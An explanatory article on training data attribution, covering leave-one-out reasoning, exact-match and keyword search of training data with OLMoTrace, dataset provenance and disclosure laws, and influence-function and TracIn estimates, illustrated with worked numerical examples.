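# Explaining model decisions by their training data

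## What it means to explain a decision by its training data

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on the examples used to train it. An attribution method scores each training example, or each group of examples, by its contribution to a chosen behaviour, such as refusing a loan or giving a particular answer in a chat. Statisticians studied an early version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they asked how far a fitted line would move if they deleted one data point. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives an example of how much one point can matter. The points lie along y = 2x except for one at x = 5, y = 1.2, which moves the fitted line so much that it fits none of the data well.

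The same question applies to a large model, even though it has billions of adjustable numbers and a line has only two. But "this decision came from that data" can mean at least three different things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

### How examples leave their mark on a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. The training program computes a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model's output misses the recorded answer. It also computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

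A model with a single parameter, θ, shows why it's hard to trace a decision back through this process. Suppose the model predicts y as θx, the loss is the squared error (θx − y)², and θ starts at 2. The first example is x = 2, y = 6. The model predicts 4 and the gradient is 2x(θx − y) = −8, so raising θ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, θ rises to 2.4. The second example is x = 1, y = 2. The model now predicts 2.4, the gradient is 0.8, and θ drops to 2.36.

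If we rerun the training without the first example, the second example already fits perfectly at θ = 2, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't move θ. The second example's effect therefore depends on whether the first one was there. Anyone can redo this arithmetic for two examples, but it is much harder for hundreds of millions, because the final parameters are the sum of many small updates and each update depends on the ones before it.

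Large language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. These models are trained in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers to questions. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens.

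### A refused loan and its neighbours

The three meanings are easiest to see in a model so simple that nobody needs to estimate anything. Suppose a bank decides each loan application with a program that finds the three past applicants most similar in income, debt and years in work, and follows the majority of the decisions they received. (This is a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, and its "training" consists of storing the old cases.) For one new applicant, the closest past case, A, and the next closest, B, were refusals, and the third, C, was an approval, so the bank refuses the loan.

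Whether the applicant would have got the loan without A in the files depends on D, the fourth-closest case, which takes A's place in the vote. If D is an approval, the vote becomes two to one in the applicant's favour and the loan is approved. If D is another refusal, the vote is still two to one against and the loan is still refused.

A is equally similar to the applicant in both situations, but the decision would have differed without A in only one of them. When D is a refusal, deleting B alone wouldn't change the decision either, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither refusal had anything to do with the outcome. If A and B are both deleted, C, D and the fifth case vote, and the applicant gets the loan if the fifth case is an approval.

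*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction by a text classifier. A small set is a warning that the prediction depends on little evidence. The person affected can also contest those few examples, which may be mislabeled or irrelevant to the case.

The third kind of claim concerns the files as a whole. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to turn down nearly everyone who was self-employed, and the new applicant is self-employed. The most similar past cases are then nearly all refusals, and deleting any one of them brings in another. A *property of the dataset* produces refusals like this one, rather than any single case, and changing that property would change many decisions at once.

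Each claim needs different evidence. Comparing two cases is enough to show that they resemble each other. Showing that a decision would have differed without a training example requires retraining the model without that example, or estimating what retraining would do. A claim about a property of the data requires training on datasets that differ in that property and comparing many decisions, because a single loan decision could change by chance.

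The nearest-neighbour program has one advantage over most models. Its decision came from the votes of A, B and C, so showing them to the applicant accurately explains how the decision was made, whatever would happen if any of them were deleted. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) builds on this by having a simple classifier of this kind make the final prediction from a neural network's internal representation of the input. The resulting explanations hold for the simple classifier but are not guaranteed to hold for the network's own predictions.

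### Looking alike and making a difference

An ordinary neural network doesn't decide by a vote among similar training examples, so those examples are a much weaker explanation of its output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, use the example of a model that is asked for the diameter of the moon and answers "3,475 kilometers". A *corroborative* attribution is a source that supports this answer, such as a good astronomy page, whether or not it was in the training data. A *contributive* attribution is a training source that mattered to the model's output, judged against a model trained without it. The astronomy page's support for the answer can't explain how this model came to give it, because the page would equally support the same answer from another model or from a lucky guess.

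Comparing texts by the model's internal representations of them, instead of by their wording, ties resemblance more closely to the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for Steerling-8B, a language model they designed to be interpretable. But they say explicitly that the retrieved documents show similarity and not causation.

Chang and colleagues measured how much finding text that states a fact differs from finding text that influences a model's answer. They took 5,415 factual prompts and had several methods pick the ten best sentences for each from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The methods included BM25, a standard keyword-search score, and their own TrackStar, which compares gradients. They then measured whether a sentence that states the fact ranked near the top, and how much the probability of the right answer rose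 when the finished model took one more training step on a retrieved sentence.

| Sentences chosen by | How high a supporting sentence ranks (1 = always first) | Average rise in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| The dataset's own annotations of which sentences state the fact | – | 0.52% |

Keyword search was clearly better at finding sentences that supported the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding sentences that influenced the model. Even sentences known to state the fact influenced the model less than those TrackStar found. The test somewhat favors TrackStar, which ranks sentences using gradients from the same finished model that the extra training step starts from. It also measures the effect of adding a sentence to training, which is not quite the same as what would have happened if the sentence had been left out.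 The gap narrowed with larger models and longer training, but it didn't close.

Image generators show a similar split. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that general-purpose image encoders, which rank training pictures only by visual similarity, can return plausible-looking top matches yet do relatively poorly in tests where researchers remove those pictures and retrain the generator.

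Retraining can also mislead, because it involves randomness that can change borderline predictions even when no data is removed. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) removed the nearest training images for each of 500 test images, retrained the network from scratch, and counted changed predictions. At most 1% changed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while 19% to 23% changed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The CIFAR-10 changes more likely came from this randomness than from the missing neighbours, since removing one neighbour changed 21.2% of the predictions and removing twenty changed 19.5%. It's hard to believe that a single image out of 50,000 determines the prediction in a fifth of cases and that removing twenty has no greater effect. The experiment had no comparison group with randomly chosen removals, so it can't separate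 the effect of removing neighbours from the effect of retraining.

Some of the influential sentences that don't state the fact are noise, but others point towards the third kind of claim. When prompted with "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", and the top-ranked web passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. If so, the passage is one of many that carry the association, and the association explains the answer better than the passage does.

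### Features, data and components

Explaining a decision by its training data is one of three common approaches, and the other two answer different questions. For the refused loan, *feature attribution* asks which parts of the input mattered: the applicant's debt, say, more than the income. *Data attribution* asks which past cases mattered. *Component attribution* asks which parts of the model mattered, for instance which neurons or layers in a network. (Writers on explainable AI often file data attribution under "example-based" explanation, a label that also covers methods which only show similar cases.)

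Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that feature, data and component attribution differ mainly in what they assign scores to, and largely share techniques. The simplest technique is to remove something and see how the output changes. In feature attribution, that can mean covering part of a photograph with a grey square. In data attribution, it means deleting an example and retraining the model. In component attribution, researchers disturb the network's internal activity, then restore one part at a time to see which part brings back the original output. All three also have versions that need less computation, which use gradients or fit a simple linear model to the results of many such changes.

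Data attribution shares techniques with methods that cover part of an image with a grey square or disturb a neuron, but its results take far more computation to check. Those methods leave the trained parameters alone, so checking an effect takes a few more runs of the same model. Checking the effect of deleting a training example requires training a new model, which is why so much of the field works with estimates.

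The approaches can also seem to disagree without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a model for which feature attribution finds no sign of reliance on sensitive attributes, but component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. Data attribution could then help find the training examples that the pattern came from, so that the dataset can be repaired before another model is trained on it. Some methods combine approaches. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) proposes a way to highlight the regions of influential training images that mattered for a prediction.

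### Four choices that fix the question

We can answer "Which data caused this?" only once we specify what "this" is, what counts as a piece of data, what hypothetical change to consider, and what is available to work with. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) organises the field around similar questions: what to attribute, to what, and how.

The *target behaviour* is the thing to be explained. For a person with a complaint, the obvious target is one answer, usually measured by its loss. But loss is affected by anything that makes the answer more or less probable, including things that have little to do with its content. Suppose a model asked for a painter's birthplace gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "Lyon" 0.2, and that without a batch of quiz pages in its training data these would be 0.2 and 0.1. The loss on "Paris" would rise from 0.92 to 1.61 without the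 quiz pages, so they look important. Yet "Paris" would still be twice as likely as "Lyon". The pages taught the model to reply with a city but didn't affect its relative preference between these two.

A contrast between two answers, such as the difference between their log-probabilities, filters this out, but someone has to choose the alternative, and the explanation covers only that comparison. A stricter test is whether the meaning of the answer would change. In the moon example, Worledge and colleagues would count a source as contributing if the model's answer without it were "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it were "3,475,000 meters".

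The target can also be the model's uncertainty. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much less certain the model's prediction would become without them. For a tendency, such as a chatbot's rate of harmful replies, the sensible target is an average over many prompts. Averaging reduces the effect of single prompts' quirks, but it can hide an example that strengthens the tendency on some prompts and weakens it on others.

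The second choice is the *unit*, which can be anything from a single token to a whole domain of text. Scoring sentences locates the exact words. Most collections store their text as documents, but a long document can get a high score by containing many loosely related statements, which Chang and colleagues suspect explains some of their noisier results. Whole sources, such as a newspaper's archive, suit decisions about licensing and removal, if the developer has recorded where each text came from.

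Scoring training examples in groups addresses the problem of A and B in the loan files, where each refusal seemed to have no effect alone but the pair had a large one. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the effect of a set of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their separate effects. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, therefore scores groups of training images. Large groups give vaguer explanations, though, since learning that "the news archive" mattered doesn't tell anyone which article to correct.

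Third, there is the *change imagined*. The standard one is removal, and the leave-one-out effect of an example is the loss on the target after training without it, minus the loss after training with it. A positive number means that the example supported the behaviour, and a negative one that it worked against it. But the loan files show how much hangs on the kind of change. Here is what happens to the decision when the bank does different things to case A:

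| Change to A | If D is an approval | If D is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Approve | Refuse |
| Count it as half a vote | Refuse | Refuse |
| Relabel it as an approval | Approve | Approve |
| Replace it with a very different applicant | Approve | Refuse |

Relabelling is the right change if someone suspects that a loan officer made a mistake with A. Removal suits a request to delete someone's data. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size, so the result can't be due to having less data.

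Down-weighting an example is more useful for neural networks than in the table, where a vote either flips or doesn't. A network's probabilities shift gradually, and a tiny reduction in an example's weight is the easiest change to handle mathematically. Influence functions, the best-known formulas for estimating influence without retraining, start from this tiny reduction. Their estimates may be wrong when extrapolated to removing the example completely.

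The access available often determines the last choice. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations, all of which assume that the training data are available. Someone who can rerun the training can ask how much an example contributed, though strictly the answer describes the training procedure, which might produce a somewhat different model if run again. Someone with checkpoints can follow an example's effect along the path that training actually took.

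Someone with only the finished model can't go back and redo its training, so Wei and colleagues argue that the question has to change from an example's contribution to the model's *sensitivity* to that example. They propose training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without the example, and averaging the difference in output over several runs. This method tests the model that people will use, but it may barely detect an example that mattered early in training and that the model has since absorbed.

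Someone with the training data but not the model can search it for similar applicants and count how often the bank refused self-employed people. They can't tell whether those similar cases or that pattern of refusals affected a decision.

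## Searching the training data for the source of an output

The most direct way to look for the source of an output is to search the training data for text that resembles it. This requires only the output and the data, without gradients, retraining, or even the model. The search is difficult because a large language model may learn from trillions of tokens, too many for a program to read through every time someone asks about an output.

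*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to search a training set of trillions of tokens in full while the user waits. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data. When a user presses a button after the model answers a question, the system highlights phrases in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data and lists the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model covered at launch, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including web pages used in pretraining and example conversations used in the final stages of training.

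### How OLMoTrace finds a phrase

OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Infini-gram*. Its index is a *suffix array*, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Here is the list for the string "aabaca", with letters standing in for tokens:

| Place in the sorted list | Text from the position to the end | Position in the string |
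|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. The first four entries begin with the letter "a", so it occurs four times. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct.

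For each token in an answer, the program first finds the longest run of tokens that starts there and also appears in the training data. This takes a single search, so the program doesn't need to try longer and longer phrases until one fails. Suppose the answer contains "abb", which isn't in the string above. Alphabetically it belongs between "abaca" and "aca". It shares two letters with "abaca" and one with "aca", and no other entry can share more, because sorting keeps entries with the same beginning together. So the longest match is "ab". The program runs these searches in parallel, then discards every match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't start or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or a line break.

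Many of the remaining matches are everyday phrases, so the program then selects the distinctive ones. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. A phrase of four tokens that each make up one in 100 tokens of the training data has a product of 10⁻⁸. A phrase of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 has a product of 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks first. The program keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest matches instead, the documents they found were less relevant.

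The program then fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more, and merges overlapping matches into one highlight. Finally, it sorts the documents by their BM25 score against the combined question and answer, and marks each document's relevance as high, medium or low.

Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens. Finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer. Disk speed is the limit, because each token of the answer requires about 960 disk reads.

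A human expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The team then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the rater while adjusting the settings. GPT-4o rated the same version slightly lower than the expert had, with averages of 1.73 and 1.28, and rated the final version 1.82 and 1.50. By its ratings, only 55% of the top five documents in the final version were on the right topic. That figure may be too high, because the team had tuned the settings to GPT-4o's ratings.

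At launch in April 2025, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE. In November 2025, Ai2 extended it to the next generation of models; its *Olmo 3* announcement uses Olmo 3-Think (32B) as the example. People who want to run their own searches can use infini-gram's API, but its *API Endpoint* documentation lists only the training data of the three launch models, not that of Olmo 3. The method would work for any language model, but it requires the complete training data, so outsiders can't use it on models whose developers keep their data private.

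### Searching by keywords and by meaning

Exact matching misses a page that gives the same fact with the words in a different order. BM25 ignores word order and scores a document by the words the document shares with the query. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Long documents get a lower score for the same words, because they are likely to contain more query words by chance.

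Suppose a query word occurs *f* times in a document of length *L*, in a collection where the average length is *A*. With typical settings, the word earns

*r* × 2.5*f* / (*f* + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × *L*/*A*)) points,

where *r* measures the word's rarity. If *n* of the *N* documents contain the word, *r* is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)).

Suppose a model has given the year in which Seattle's Space Needle was built, and someone searches 1,000 documents, averaging 100 words each, for "needle" and "built". "Needle" appears in nine documents, so its rarity is 4.66, and "built" appears in 200, so its rarity is 1.61.

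| Document | Length in words | "needle" | "built" | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short page on the Space Needle | 100 | 1 | 1 | 6.27 |
| Page on house construction | 100 | 0 | 5 | 3.09 |
| Long guide to Seattle | 400 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Page with the sentence "Seattle's famous tower went up in 1962" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last page scores zero even though it answers the question, but *embedding search* can find pages like it. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For example, with two numbers per passage, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0. Real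 embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Searching by embedding has weaknesses too. Two sentences that differ only in a date can have nearly the same embedding, even if the date is what needs explaining. The embedding network is usually a different model from the one that gave the answer, so passages it treats as similar may have had quite different effects in training. Someone also has to run the network over every passage in the collection before the first search.

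The best search method depends on what needs explaining. Exact matching suits questions about wording, such as whether a chatbot copied an author's paragraph. BM25 suits names, numbers and technical terms, which a source is likely to contain even if it phrases everything else differently. Embedding search suits paraphrases, translations and general ideas. OLMoTrace combines two of these methods, using exact matching to narrow billions of documents to a few hundred at most and then BM25 to rank them.

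### What a record of origin adds

A search returns a piece of text and shows that it was in the training data. Explaining anything more about the text requires its provenance, which is the record of where it came from and how it was processed before training.

A document's source lets a reader judge whether the text is reliable. For most pretraining documents, OLMoTrace gives the address of the original web page. The licence shows whether the developer had permission to use the text, and on what terms. The date can rule a document out, because a page that appeared after the developer stopped collecting data can't have contributed to the output.

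The processing history shows how the text the model was trained on differs from the original. For Olmo 3, Ai2 started from a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, including scientific PDFs that a program had converted to text. Ai2 then removed duplicates, filtered for quality and raised the share of code and mathematics, which left a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. If the model repeats a wrong number from a scientific paper, this history helps someone check whether the mistake was in the paper or came from the conversion. The version of the data someone searches also matters, because a document in the larger pool may never have been used in training.

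Dataset records are often incomplete or wrong. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, examined more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular hosting sites over 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%. In 2024, the group traced text, speech and video datasets back to their original sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources that restricted commercial use. A dataset's own licence is therefore an unreliable indication of the terms that apply to its contents.

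Text written by other models also limits tracing, even in open datasets. *Open and Shut*, from the newsletter argmin, points out that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of Olmo's mathematics data and took some examples of complex reasoning from GPT-4. Someone who traces an Olmo answer to one of these examples can learn which model wrote it, but can't trace it further because the training data of Qwen and GPT-4 aren't public.

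### What the law makes developers disclose

For most commercial models, outsiders have only the information about training data that the developer chooses or is required to publish. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, such as licensed data, user data and text generated by AI. For data scraped from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also describe how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

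The template came into force on 2 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*, and providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law aims to help people exercise their rights over copyrighted work and personal data, but a published summary can still be too vague to use. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) therefore proposes a framework for judging the summaries.

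California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of information that the summary must include, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected the data, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it.

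The AI company xAI sued to overturn the law as unconstitutional. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed to doubt its case, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

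The summaries required by the California and European laws can show people where to look, but they don't provide a way to connect a document to an answer. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on a particular drawing. The summary may name a dataset and a collection period that the illustrator can check, but California's law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A European summary might likewise show that a newspaper's website was among the most heavily scraped, without showing which articles the provider took.

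### Why a match is not a cause

Even a perfect search of all the training data would have the same problem as the loan files, where the most similar case may have made no difference. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents OLMoTrace finds caused the output.

Many matches are coincidences. In their study of infini-gram, Liu and colleagues measured how much ordinary human writing overlaps with a collection that doesn't contain it. They used texts that the makers of the Pile, a large public collection, had set aside for testing. They filtered the rest of the Pile to remove documents that overlapped too much with these texts, which left 360 billion tokens. For at least half of the tokens in the human-written texts, the six or more tokens just before the token also appeared in the same order somewhere in the filtered collection. These matches aren't evidence that the writers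 took the phrases from the Pile. The training data of OLMo 2 are more than 12 times as large as this filtered collection, so chance matches should be longer.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), the developer and blogger Simon Willison describes asking the Olmo 3 32B Think model for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about somebody else, and none of the documents that he saw in the results had anything to do with him. Pages like these might explain the style of the model's biographies, but they don't explain the false claims.

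A relevant matching document may be one of a great many like it. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, according to infini-gram's documentation. If a model trained on RedPajama writes the name correctly, a search tool can display ten documents that contain it, but deleting those ten would leave more than two million occurrences. The name's frequency across the dataset explains the output better than those ten documents do. Liu and colleagues note that most of OLMoTrace's matches occur no more than ten times, because the program looks for the longest ones. But a fact can have only ten exact matches and still appear in thousands of pages that word it differently.

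Paraphrase can also make a search miss text that did matter. A model may learn a fact from a page that shares no phrase with its answer. It may also rely on text that doesn't state the fact, such as the passage about another Alemayehu that Chang and colleagues found for "Addis Ababa".

### What a verbatim match does establish

A long, distinctive match proves that the wording was in the training data, so the model could have learned it there. Sometimes that is all someone needs to know. In one example, Liu and colleagues had an OLMo model write a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace found a line from the story, "I'm going on an adventure", in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. This shows that the model didn't invent the line, but it doesn't show that the model got it from that piece, since the line is also famous from the film of *The Hobbit* and fans have quoted it all over the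 web.

In a similar example from mathematics, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American competition. One step was to calculate the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, which is 210. OLMoTrace found the whole calculation, written in exactly the same way, in the data from the last stages of training. The correct step is only weak evidence that the model can do such calculations, because it could have memorised this one. The match isn't evidence that the model can't do them, though. Asking it for similar calculations that don't appear in the data would be a better test.

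Fact checking is different because its purpose is to establish whether an answer is true, not how the model came to give it. Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, a guide to reading OLMoTrace's results, gives the example of a sentence saying that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, which appears in ten training documents. Ai2 says that users can be more confident in the claim if they check that the documents come from sources they trust. Checking the sources matters more than counting the documents, because websites copy from one another and all ten copies may come from one author.

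The same guide has the most convincing case of a match that points to a cause. The 13B model gave users August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Ai2 knew this was false because the pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the date in examples from post-training, the stage that trains the model to answer users. Coincidence is unlikely, because the claim was specific and wrong, and the matching text came from examples of how to answer. Ai2 sensibly removed such dates from the post-training data of its 32B model. But the two models differ in size as well as data, so comparing them can't show that the examples caused the error. To show that, Ai2 would have to retrain the 13B model without the examples and ask it the same question.

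## Estimating influence from gradients

Ai2 suspected one batch of examples, so retraining a single model would be enough to test that suspicion. Someone with no specific examples in mind would have to retrain the model once for each of millions of examples. *Influence functions* estimate the results of that retraining from the existing model's gradients and the curvature of its training loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from statistics into deep learning.

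### Giving one example a little more weight

Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimize R(θ), the average loss over *n* examples. Suppose it has found the exact minimum. The gradient of R is zero there, because otherwise a small change in θ could reduce the loss further.

Now give one example, *z*, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) plus ε times the loss on *z*. The minimum shifts by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. Two things contribute to that total. The extra weight adds ε*g*_z, where *g*_z is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The shift changes the gradient of R from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. So

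HΔ + ε*g*_z ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹*g*_z.

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. The parameters then move by about (1/*n*) H⁻¹*g*_z. To turn this into a change in the target behaviour, multiply it by the target's own gradient, *g*_f:

change in target when *z* is absent ≈ (1/*n*) *g*_f · H⁻¹*g*_z

(The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.)

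The sign convention is the same as for the leave-one-out effect, so when the target is a loss, a positive number means that *z* supported the answer. Koh and Liang's main formula has the opposite sign, because it describes adding weight to *z*, and it leaves out the 1/*n*. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which version each paper uses.

The gradient of the training example, *g*_z, measures how strongly the example would still change the finished model. Outliers and ambiguous examples have large gradients because the model fits them badly. An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it gets almost no estimated influence, even if the fit is good because the model learned so much from that example. Deng and colleagues list this among the known problems of influence functions.

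The gradient of the target, *g*_f, identifies which pulls on the parameters affect the behaviour in question. An example can move the parameters a lot without affecting the answer if the answer doesn't depend on the parameters that moved.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how much the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters move. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, and an example's gradient has magnitude 1 for each. Dividing by the curvature gives moves proportional to 0.25 and 4. The second parameter moves sixteen times as far because moving it barely raises the loss on the other examples.

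Koh and Liang tried the formula on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data, so that three of the four left had been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when they applied the influence function to a child the model got wrong, the four children in the training data ranked highest, each with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient.

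### Four numbers and their mean

A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. The model is a single number θ, fit to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(θ − *z*)² for each example *z*. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4. The target is the loss on a test point at 2, which is ½(4 − 2)² = 2.

Without the 10, the mean is 2. In the formula, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the curvature is 1 and *n* is 4, so the fit should move by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The gradient for the test point is 4 − 2 = 2, so its loss should change by 2 × (−1.5) = −3.

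| After removing the 10 | Actual change | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted number | −2 | −1.5 |
| Loss on the test point | −2 | −3 |

The formula correctly shows that the 10 worsens the prediction at 2. But its estimate lowers the loss from 2 to −1, which is impossible for a squared error.

The formula underestimates how far the fitted number moves because it uses the curvature of all four examples. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing the estimated move of 1.5 by ¾ gives the true move of 2. Koh and Liang include this correction at first in their derivation, then drop it because it is negligible when ε is tiny. For a mean, the formula always gives (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true move, which is three quarters for four examples and 99.9999% for a million.

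The formula also introduces an error in the loss, because it assumes that the test loss keeps falling as steeply as it does at θ = 4. The slope actually shrinks steadily and reaches zero at θ = 2. With the correct move of −2, the formula would have predicted an even larger fall of 4, so the error in the fit partly offset the error in the loss.

Both errors are tiny when the removed example is one of millions and barely moves the parameters, but they grow when a large group is removed. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a further correction for groups, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the actual effects.

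### The cost of the formula, and TracIn

The Hessian, H, has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes H far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it. A program can multiply H by a list of numbers without building H, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and repeated multiplications give estimates that approach H⁻¹ times the list. One method, LiSSA, starts with the list *v* and repeatedly replaces its estimate with *v* + (1 − H) × the old estimate. If H is 0.5 and *v* is 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1 / 0.5 = 2.

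If the program does this for the target's gradient first, it can reuse the result for every training example. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for each target, and that each step takes at least as much compute as calculating a gradient. They add that calculating the gradient of every example in a pretraining collection takes as much compute as pretraining itself.

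Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the target's loss during training and credits each change to the example used in that step. With a step size of η, a step lowers the loss by about η × (*g*_z · *g*_f), with both gradients computed at that step. TracIn sums these amounts over the training run.

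The one-parameter model from earlier moved from θ = 2 to 2.4 on its first example and back to 2.36 on its second. Suppose the target is its squared error on a new case, x = 1, y = 3. At θ = 2 the target's gradient is −2 and the first example's is −8, so TracIn estimates that the first example reduced the target by 0.05 × (−8) × (−2) = 0.8.

| Example | TracIn score | Actual leave-one-out effect |
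|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Second | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Most of the error for the first example comes from the straight-line estimate, since the loss fell by 0.64 in that step, from 1 to 0.36. The rest comes from the second example moving θ back a little, which it did only because the first had moved it. TracIn attributes that change entirely to the second example, so it misses how one example changes the effect of later ones.

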